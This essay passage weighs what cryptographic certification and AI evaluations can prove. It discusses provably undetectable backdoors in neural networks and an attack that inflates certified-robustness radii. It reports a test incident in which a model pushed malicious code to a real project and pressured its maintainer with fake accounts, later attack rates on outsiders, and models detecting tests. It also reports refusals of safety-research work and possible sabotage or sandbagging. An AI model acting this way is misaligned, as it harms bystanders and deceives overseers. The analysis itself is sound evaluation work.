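| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |

Products with a higher EAL therefore tended to have milder flaws, but not noticeably fewer. Janovsky and colleagues call the links with severity strong, which seems generous, since a correlation of −0.28 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the severity rankings. The correlation also does not show that the extra checking made the flaws milder, because vendors may choose high levels for simpler products or for those they already build with more care. The study had no matched group of uncertified products, so it cannot show whether certified products are safer than uncertified ones.

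A follow-up study, *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), mapped how certified products depend on one another. About a dozen components, mostly smart-card chips, underlie more than 10 per cent of all certified products. The component with the most dependents was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, and 77 other certified products relied on it directly or indirectly. Reusing a certified chip saves each vendor from evaluating it again, but one missed flaw can then spread to many products.

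Both studies found vendors using the scope of a certificate to deal with flaws. In some cases, a vendor responded to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered instead of fixing the product, which can be reasonable if nobody can update the component. In others, the vendor argued that the flaw lay outside the evaluated part and gave the reasons only in a confidential report. An odd example is a certified network camera whose evaluators assumed a safe network. According to its certification report, "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". Common Criteria allows such assumptions, but this one excludes the attack that the camera's owner has most reason to fear.

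### Web sites with a trust seal

A trust seal is a logo that a web site displays to show that an outside organisation has approved its practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether sites with seals deserved more trust than others. A seal is good news only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do, that is, if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

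Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots entered a different email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. The robots also installed the programs a site offered on a virtual computer, then scanned that computer for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Edelman reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4 per cent of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy. Moore, in *Economics*, puts the figure for all sites at 2.5 per cent. These figures imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to hold the seal, so a sensible visitor should have treated the seal as a mild warning.

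TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. Excessive strictness alone would not explain the result, because it would affect sites with and without seals. It could do so if SiteAdvisor was especially strict with the kinds of site that seek seals, such as shops with registration forms. Edelman partly answered this objection by repeating the comparison among complex commercial sites only, and the difference remained.

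The likely cause was weak checking. TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' own statements and on complaints, and Edelman found a report of only two revocations in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led TRUSTe to require a change. BBBOnline, a rival seal, had somewhat stricter requirements and was some evidence that a site was trustworthy.

A certificate can separate good vendors from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less to obtain. FIPS 140 meets this condition better than TRUSTe, because a vendor whose cipher gives wrong answers must fix the cipher to pass. But if the flaw is in something the laboratory doesn't examine, such as a seed from outside the module, a careless vendor can get the certificate as cheaply as a careful one.

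Edelman measured the sites but did not test what their visitors understood. He cites an earlier study in which merchants with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers, so some shoppers evidently value the seal. An experiment could test whether disclaimers change buyers' expectations by showing purchasing officers the same certificate with and without its caveats and asking what they would expect of the product. Neither Edelman nor the researchers who studied Common Criteria ran such an experiment, so their results do not establish that disclaimers correct buyers' expectations.

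### Scope lost in marketing

On 4 March 2025 the Swedish security company Clavister announced that its "latest AI-powered software", cOS Core 15, had received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. In June, Clavister clarified that the AI functions were not in themselves part of the Security Target.

The March announcement was literally true, because the software was certified and did contain AI functions. But a reader would naturally have assumed that the certificate covered the feature it described. Customers could have checked this in the Security Target, but those who saw only the announcement had no reason to think they needed to. The correction took about three months.

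A press release from UD Info (2026), which makes storage drives, contains a smaller mistake. The headline says the drives have achieved FIPS 140-3 validation, while the text says the cryptographic module inside them has. NIST's set phrase for a product that contains a validated module is "FIPS 140-3 Inside".

Vendors have reasons to keep the certified part of a product small, since a small module is quicker to test and easier to keep unchanged. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk for developers, Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory, recommends the "smallest usable boundary" and says there are "no brownie points for larger scope". But a smaller boundary leaves more of the product unexamined. Pomcor's *Cryptographic Module Standards at a Crossroads after Snowden's Revelations* reports a conference talk in which Ashit Vora said that vendors could shrink the boundary to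 leave out key management.

### Queues, patches and expiry

According to Lawlor, a simple FIPS module needed two to four months of testing in 2025, then waited about 13 to 15 months in the queue. The programme had about 15 people and 236 modules in process, and it issued seven validations in total in August and September. At that rate, clearing the queue would have taken more than five years, which is longer than a certificate lasts. The programme planned to review simpler modules faster and eliminate the queue by mid-2026. Interim validation, which it had tried earlier, had not shortened the wait much.

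The government is not responsible for every delay. One Linux module was on the list for at least 1,366 days, according to sec-certs' *Summit Linux FIPS Core Crypto Module*. It spent about 380 days waiting for review, 19 under review, and more than 950 in "coordination", the stage in which the laboratory and vendor resolve the reviewers' comments. This is an extreme case, but it suggests that adding reviewers would not be enough to remove the wait.

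The purchasing rule turns such delays into security problems when agencies need new cryptography. Post-quantum algorithms, designed to resist attack by future quantum computers, are already in ordinary browsers. Hurst (2026) points out in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that OpenSSL released a version with two of them in April 2025 but did not get a validation certificate for its module until November 2026, about 19 months later. In December 2026, only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either algorithm. Even after a module is validated, customers may have to wait for a vendor to build it into a product. An agency that switched early to unvalidated software would have had better protection against quantum attacks, but NIST would have counted its data as plaintext.

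Patches raise the same problem more urgently. Users of the certified NetScaler build, for example, had to choose between keeping a known flaw and installing an uncertified fix. Both schemes have shorter procedures for some changes. Under Common Criteria, a vendor can use a "maintenance update" for a minor change, but a significant change needs a new evaluation, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

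Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates for products with known flaws. One vendor used an update to fix three vulnerabilities that were already public before the product was first certified three years earlier. Another kept a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would leave it switched off. Both certificates may have remained accurate, but the first vendor's customers could have been exposed for three years.

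Expiry dates limit how long buyers rely on old evidence, but they apply whether or not anyone has found a flaw in the product. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) gives 21 September 2026 as the date when the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the historical list. Agencies can keep those modules in existing systems but should not buy them for new ones, so a module with an undiscovered flaw could stay in use wherever an agency had already installed it. By October 2025, according to Lawlor, vendors could no longer revalidate FIPS 140-2 modules. A vendor that repaired one after that had to seek validation under the new standard or leave its customers with an unvalidated repair.

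### What validation gives buyers

The public record is biased against the laboratories. When a certified product fails, researchers publish the flaw. When a laboratory finds a mistake before certification, the vendor can correct it and submit a clean report, and outsiders usually don't hear about it. Known-answer tests, at least, can catch serious errors. Janovsky and colleagues note that laboratories often keep their methods and results confidential, and recommend releasing at least some automated tests and their results. A count of the errors that laboratories found and vendors fixed would be even more useful, because it would measure a benefit that published failures don't show.

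Preparing for an evaluation can also improve a product. Janovsky and colleagues write that vendors may add safeguards to certified products that uncertified counterparts lack, but do not measure how often this happens. Despite the warning in its title, 808bits defends "no validation, no purchase" as a sensible minimum and credits FIPS 140 with driving out a generation of bogus encryption products.

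A shared minimum also saves work. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) claim this advantage for Common Criteria in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*. Without certificates that many countries accept, each government would have to repeat the tests or trust the vendor, and small agencies would probably trust the vendor.

Certification also produces public documents that can help trace a flaw to the products it affects. An Austrian notice about the ROCA flaw, sent to all EU members in June 2017, named two certified smart-card products but not the maker of the chip inside them. Estonia did not realise until September that its identity cards were affected. The two products' certificates led to the Infineon chips and the exact version of the faulty software library. Estonia's cards had a different chip with the same library, so someone who understood the flaw could have found them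 by listing every chip with that version and then the products that used those chips. Janovsky and colleagues' software matched 16 certificates to the flaw's entry in the vulnerability database and found 119 more that referred to those 16. A plain search of the Common Criteria website for the library version found only 32. An uncertified card might have had no public list of components to search.

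## What testing an AI system can show

Investigators could trace the ROCA flaw from one product to the next because the certificates named exact versions of chips and software. An AI model can be identified just as exactly. It is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file can calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that would change if even one weight changed.

Three things make a random number generator testable: a fixed version, an exact specification for the DRBG, and a model of the process behind the entropy source.

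Most AI systems have neither a specification nor a model of this kind. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares ordinary software for automatic braking with an AI that does the same job. In the ordinary software, the designer decides in advance how the car responds to each sensor reading, and a reviewer can compare the code with those decisions. The AI determines its response on the road, after testing. A chatbot is even harder to specify. Its developer can write down principles for its answers, but two good answers to the same question may have no sentences in common.

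Even the fingerprint identifies only the weights. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and surrounding software, and an operator can change all of these without altering the weights.

### Certified robustness

AI comes closest to meeting all three conditions in one branch of image classification. A classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel an adversarial example, a copy with changes too slight for a person to notice. A developer can train the classifier to resist known attacks, but attackers then look for others. With randomised smoothing, the developer instead calculates a distance for a particular image within which no change should alter the label, whatever attack produced it.

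The method has four steps:

1. The tester makes thousands of copies of the image and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. The classifier labels every copy. The most common label becomes the answer of the "smoothed" classifier.
3. From the counts, the tester calculates a lower bound, p_A, on the probability of the most common label and an upper bound, p_B, on the probability of the runner-up.
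4. The tester uses these bounds to calculate the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. In a normal distribution, 99 per cent of values lie below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

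For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. An attacker could shift every value by 0.02, about five steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and stay within that radius, so the smoothed classifier's answer would not change. The answer would also stay the same if the attacker instead moved a single value from 0 to 1.

The tester can make such an exact claim because they generate the noise and therefore know its distribution. The only remaining uncertainty is sampling error, which the tester can also calculate. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the lower bound p_A at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.9993, and the radius is about 3.2σ. Even a more robust classifier would need more samples to get a larger radius.

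Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness of this kind is not enough to make a model secure. The certificate shows that the label stays the same for nearby images, but the label may be wrong. They imagine a useless classifier that ignores the image and always favours the same label, with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5 and p_B = 0.25, every image would get a certified radius of 0.34.

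An attacker may also have altered the image before the tester saw it. The certified radius is then centered on an adversarial example, and nobody can tell this from the certificate. A validated DRBG has the same weakness, because it will correctly expand a seed that an attacker already knows.

The radius also covers only one kind of change. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values so much that the result usually lies outside the radius, even though a person would still recognise it. The certificate does not address back doors or theft of the model. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who sees the radius learns where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

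Their larger worry is that someone who deploys a "certifiably robust" model will see no need for other precautions. They suggest that today's guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security". This worry rests on a prediction about how deployers will react, but the mathematical limits hold regardless.

### A tampered generator behind the certificate

Smoothing needs a lot of random noise, usually generated by third-party software. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tested what happens if an attacker has altered the generator. They modified PCG64, the default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, so that the noise no longer followed a normal distribution. In one set of experiments, they turned some or all of the negative noise values positive.

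They used 500 small images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each and σ = 0.25. In the strongest version of that attack, 28 per cent of the images for which they could compare radii received a certified radius at least 1.5 times the correct one, and the worst radius was 81 times too large. A milder version, which changed fewer of the signs, still produced one radius 18 times too large.

These errors matter because adversarial examples become easier to find outside the true radius, where a user with an inflated certificate would believe that none existed. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier results on a larger set of images, in which the chance of finding an adversarial example was 17 per cent at 1.5 times the radius and 53 per cent at twice the radius.

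Three tests in NIST's statistical test suite caught every attack when Dahiya and colleagues ran them on million-bit streams, although the researchers present the attacks as hard to detect and say that the suite misses them with its default parameters. They ran each test on 1,000 streams, and NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 980 times. One of the three tests, which counts ones, passed only 299 streams from the milder sign-changing generator. The attacks escaped detection only on shorter streams, up to about 100,000 bits.

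A tester could easily collect enough data. Each noisy copy of an image needs 3,072 random values of 64 bits each, or almost 200,000 bits. The strongest attack should also have been visible in the classifier's accuracy. It has the same effect as replacing normal noise with its absolute value, which reduced the number of correct answers from 374 to 314 out of 500. Dahiya and colleagues think a user might accept this drop, because smoothing always reduces accuracy somewhat.

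A known-answer test would have been more direct. PCG64 is deterministic, so a tester could give it a fixed seed and compare its output with that of a clean copy. The altered generator's output would have differed almost immediately. As with Juniper's self-test, this works only if the attacker cannot also change the stored answers.

A validated cryptographic generator would remove only part of the risk. Cryptographers need output that an attacker cannot predict, but smoothing needs noise with the right distribution. Separate code turns the generator's uniform bits into normal noise, and a certificate for the generator would not cover that code. Dahiya and colleagues therefore want tests of the final distribution, but they found that no single normality test reliably caught every attack.

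### What a run of clean trials leaves open

In smoothing, the tester creates the variation that the certificate covers. Someone who tests a chatbot or a coding agent usually has to run a sample of tasks and count the failures. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

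(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For large n this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 failure-free trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.03 per cent. If people then use the system 100 million times in similar ways, a failure rate at that limit would produce about 30,000 failures. The real number may be zero, but the tester cannot tell from these trials. To lower the limit to 30 failures, the tester would need ten million failure-free trials.

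Industries that certify critical equipment ask for much more. Lohn's comparison of their standards includes an aviation limit of about one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system meets that limit. Aviation certifiers do not try to prove software reliability that way. According to one of their standards, nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they would a random hardware failure.

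The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and neither assumption is likely to be true. Someone who runs 100 scenarios 100 times each has 10,000 trials but has sampled only 100 scenarios. If the model passes every trial, the ceiling on the share of similar scenarios in which it would fail is 3 per cent, a hundred times the ceiling that 10,000 independent trials would give.

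Copies of a model also share their weaknesses. Lohn explains that engineers can build a very reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. Human operators differ from one another, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. But a million copies of one model have the same weights, so a question that misleads one will probably mislead the rest.

Results from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how much a failure rate depends on the choice of trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts that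 the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work found the same four, or one per 120 million.

Both rates are correct for the transcripts they describe, but neither gives a customer the rate for a new use. In all four incidents, Anthropic's testing partner had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet while telling Claude it was not. A tester who drew 10,000 transcripts at random from the wider set would have had less than a one in 10,000 chance of including any of the incidents.

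A deliberate attack breaks the assumption. Suppose one input in a trillion makes a model fail. In 10,000 random trials, a tester has a one in 100 million chance of finding such an input, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. NIST avoids this problem for entropy sources by rating them on min-entropy, a worst-case measure. Nobody knows how to calculate the equivalent for a large AI model, which is the failure rate on the worst input an attacker could find.

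### Back doors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest developer could know such an input from the start. A back door in a model is a hidden change that lets whoever holds a secret alter the model's output, while the model behaves normally for everyone else. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some back doors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient procedure can tell a model with the back door from an honest one noticeably better than guessing. Barker and colleagues define the security of a random number generator in almost the same way.

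The theorem's scope depends on what the tester can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the two cases that Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish. In the "black-box" case, the tester can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs. In the "white-box" case, the tester also has every weight and all the training data.

The black-box result applies to any kind of model. It uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, and a tester without the key has no practical chance of producing one. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and almost all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

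A tester with access to the model's weights is in a better position. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the part that checks the signature is plainly visible in the weights, so a tester could easily find it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box result for a much narrower class of models, which have a layer of random numbers that training doesn't change. A dishonest trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and plant the back door just by choosing those numbers in a special way. The proof relies on certain mathematical problems being hard, such as one that cryptographers call "continuous learning with errors". *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the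 weights of an already trained model.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to networks with many layers. They make three assumptions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as the pixels of an ordinary image are.

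The back door is a secret set of numbers, z. If the trainer adds z to any input, the new input is very different but the output is almost the same. An attacker could use such pairs of inputs to make a sensitive system miss something or raise a false alarm. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding such a pair without z would take an impractical amount of computing.

The honest and dishonest versions of the network are statistically so similar that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The difference shrinks as the first layer compresses more. Ignoring slowly growing factors, a tester could beat guessing by at most about one percentage point if the layer reduced a million input values to 100. An honest network of this type also contains pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output. The dishonest trainer has the advantage of knowing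 how to find these pairs, much as the person who chose Dual EC's constants could know the number that unlocked it.

The comparison also suggests a partial remedy. A trainer could derive the first layer from a published seed, and an auditor could recalculate it to confirm the match. A dishonest trainer would then have little room to choose special values. This checks conformance to a procedure, and it is useful because no examination of the finished model could replace it.

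None of these results shows that a commercial model contains a back door. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem is narrower than their claim that detecting back doors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. Other researchers' construction covers arbitrary networks and language models, but it depends on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. It may also be possible to remove a back door without detecting it, an idea that Goldwasser and three colleagues explored in a 2025 paper that *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites.

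An auditor can still report which searches for back doors were carried out and what they found. But for the kinds of model the theorems cover, a search that finds nothing is no evidence that the model lacks a back door of the kind described.

### A benchmark with faulty tests

A simpler problem with tests of ordinary ability is that the test may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers have widely used to compare models. Each task comes from a problem report in an open-source project. The model reads the report and changes the code, and it passes if the changed code passes tests the model has not seen. OpenAI, which published the set in August 2024, had three software engineers review every task.

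OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that that review missed many faults. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description did not specify.

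Those 82 tasks are about 16 per cent of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI reports its own runs of the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If the 82 tasks are almost impossible, a perfect programmer who saw only the descriptions would score about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent. A model could score higher if it had memorised the answers, and OpenAI found signs of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option with a specific name, which GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original solution or exact wording for some tasks.

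NIST's known-answer tests for DRBGs largely avoid both faults. Each question has only one correct answer, so a test can't reject a valid alternative, and the server can generate new questions for each vendor and calculate the answers automatically. For a new programming task, people have to write it, decide which solutions are acceptable and check the tests. Once they publish it, developers may train the next model on it.

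### How hard the testers try

A score also depends on elicitation, which is how hard testers try to bring out everything a model can do. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models read files, run commands and submit their changes. It also changed the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could process. When it evaluated key models again, their scores improved significantly. By contrast, leaving out 16 tasks that did not run reliably would have lowered one model's published score only from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent.

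The earlier scores accurately recorded what those models had done with the earlier software but understated what the models could do. Success on a task shows that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the tester gave it poor tools or too little time. An auditor can therefore certify that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than that it lacks one.

A model may also deliberately perform below its ability. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports tests for a related behaviour at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in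 safety research tasks.

Testers have to establish what a model can do in a capability test and what it will do in an alignment test. A refusal is easy to recognise, but the tester still has no measurement of the ability. Skilful sabotage could look like an ordinary mistake, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of its absence than it would be for a fault that always leaves detectable signs. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for this kind of behaviour as "still nascent".

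### Behaviour in a test and behaviour at work

In July 2026, some models that UK AISI was testing acted against people outside the test. In one exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute ran such tests with internet access and with some safety filters off, to find out how much the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

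UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), includes a replay of the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 resumed the task from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited the summary to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

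With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

An examiner who only asked Mythos 5 about proper conduct would have heard mostly correct answers. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in just three models. OpenSSL's Dual EC code had a similar split between its test mode and real use.

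To find out whether the incident was a fluke, they built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in them. In each scenario, the model had a permitted target but could also attack people who were not part of the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack on an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
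| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero, but a buyer should interpret their scores differently. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5's stated reasons were mostly the kind a tester would hope for. A certificate that reported only the attack rate would not show this difference.

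The result for Opus 5.5 has a different weakness, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time. The newer Anthropic models rarely or never attacked, but they suspected a test much more often. They may have become better behaved or just better at spotting tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

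Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, while no other model did so in more than 24 per cent. It may have attacked because it believed that nobody could get hurt, in which case the 32 per cent figure would overstate the risk in real work. The attacks still broke its instructions.

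These findings come only from cybersecurity exercises, and much of the evidence is the models' own written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour. But even the possibility that a model knows it is being tested makes AI harder to certify than a generator. A generator behaves differently in the laboratory only if someone writes code that makes it do so, deliberately or by mistake, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A more capable model may recognise more of them.

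### What an auditor can establish

The table sorts common claims about an AI system by the strength of evidence that an auditor can now obtain.

| Claim | What an auditor can do now | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| These are the weights that the laboratory tested | Check exactly, by comparing hashes | The hash does not cover instructions, tools or surrounding software |
| The laboratory ran a listed test and recorded this score | Check exactly, from the logs or by repeating the run | The test may be faulty, or the model may have seen the answers |
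| The developer has documented the required controls | Check exactly, by reading the documents | Staff may not follow them |
| No change within radius R alters this classifier's label | Estimate, with a stated confidence | The label may be wrong, and the noise must have the right distribution |
| The system rarely fails on tasks like those in the test | Estimate, with a ceiling near 3/n after n clean independent trials | Real tasks may differ, and failures may occur together |
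| The model can do a given task | Establish by a successful run, or estimate a success rate | A low rate may reflect poor elicitation |
| The model cannot do a given task | Not yet establish | Better tools, more effort or a more willing model may succeed |
| The system rarely fails in real use or under attack | Not yet establish | Nobody has a reliable model of future users, and attackers choose their inputs |
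| The model has no back door | Not yet establish | For some kinds of model, no efficient test can detect one |
| The model behaves the same when it does not suspect a test | Not yet establish | Testers cannot be sure what the model has recognised |

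## What AI evaluators and auditors put in their statements today

Once an auditor has evidence about an AI system, the wording of the statement determines how much a reader can conclude from it. Accountants have standard forms for this. Suppose an AI developer claims to answer 95 per cent of safety reports from the public within a day, and hires an accountant to examine the claim. The accountant could write any of three kinds of report:

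| Form | What the accountant does | What the accountant writes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Tests enough records and controls to make a wrong conclusion unlikely | In our opinion, the figure is fairly stated in all material respects |
| Limited assurance | Mostly asks questions and looks for figures that do not fit | Nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the figure is materially wrong |
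| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out steps that the client accepted in advance | We selected 60 reports and found that the developer answered 56 within a day |

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board sets the international rules for these reports in ISAE 3000 and ISRS 4400. Reasonable assurance means high confidence, not a guarantee. A limited assurance report deliberately uses a double negative because the accountant found nothing wrong but did not check enough to vouch for the figure. In an agreed-upon procedures report, the accountant gives no opinion, so readers have to decide for themselves what 56 out of 60 means. That result is weak evidence here, because a developer whose true figure was 90 per cent could easily get it too.

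AI evaluators seldom use these terms, but most of their statements resemble one of the three.

### What the UK institute declines to say

The UK AI Security Institute does not declare models safe. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under the institute's earlier name, describes its evaluations as "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety" and adds that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" The institute gives developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy and takes no responsibility for their decisions to release a model.

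AISI's non-endorsement clause resembles the one on FIPS 140 certificates, but AISI disclaims more than NIST does. NIST validates the laboratory's test results, though it gives no warranty for the module, whereas AISI does not warrant even its own findings.

The two bodies also have different reasons for withholding an endorsement. NIST leaves the final judgement to the module's operator, who knows what information the module will protect, and better tests would not change that. AISI's reason is that safety testing is "a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice". By that reasoning, it could start calling models safe once the science matures.

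AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* makes the same argument about certification, saying the science is "too nascent" for it. The paper describes certification as confident assurance that a system is safe. Cryptographic certifiers use the word more narrowly, to mean that a product met specified requirements. AISI's argument therefore counts against certificates of safety but not against certificates of conformance.

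*Early lessons* also explains how much testing lies behind a result. The institute was piloting three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. AISI has low confidence that they bring out the most a model can do.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks and add manual work, such as new ways of attacking the model's safeguards.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks and include full expert "red-teaming", in which specialists try to make the model do harmful things.

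In AISI's tiered evaluations, a worrying result in one tier triggers the next, but under Common Criteria a developer pays for a deeper evaluation whether or not anyone suspects a problem. AISI's approach saves effort, but a model that underperforms in the automated tests, deliberately or because of poor elicitation, may never get the closer examination that would reveal the underperformance. AISI lists false negatives in the lower tiers as an open scientific question.

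Every cryptographic certificate names the product, but when the institute published early results for several models in May 2024, it declined to name the models, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. A buyer could learn something about AI in general from those results but nothing about a particular model. AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests.

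### A result reported with its conditions

The institute now names models and reports its test conditions alongside the results. For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI explains immediately after this result that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what the models would do in public deployment.

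The abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), has two sentences. The second is the caveat about safeguards, and neither gives the result. By contrast, a vendor who prints "FIPS 140-3 validated" on a box gives the result without any caveat.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the other conditions. Several made the attack easier:

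- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows defences, including one that protects stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A wrongly configured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not first have to break into the outward-facing ones.

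The router fault matters most for interpreting the result, because the test shows only that the models could take over the research systems after a head start, not that they could have got past the outer machines without one. Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. The effect of the network's small size and tidiness is less clear. Real companies have cloud services that Zero Energy lacks, but they also have forgotten old machines, which tend to help attackers.

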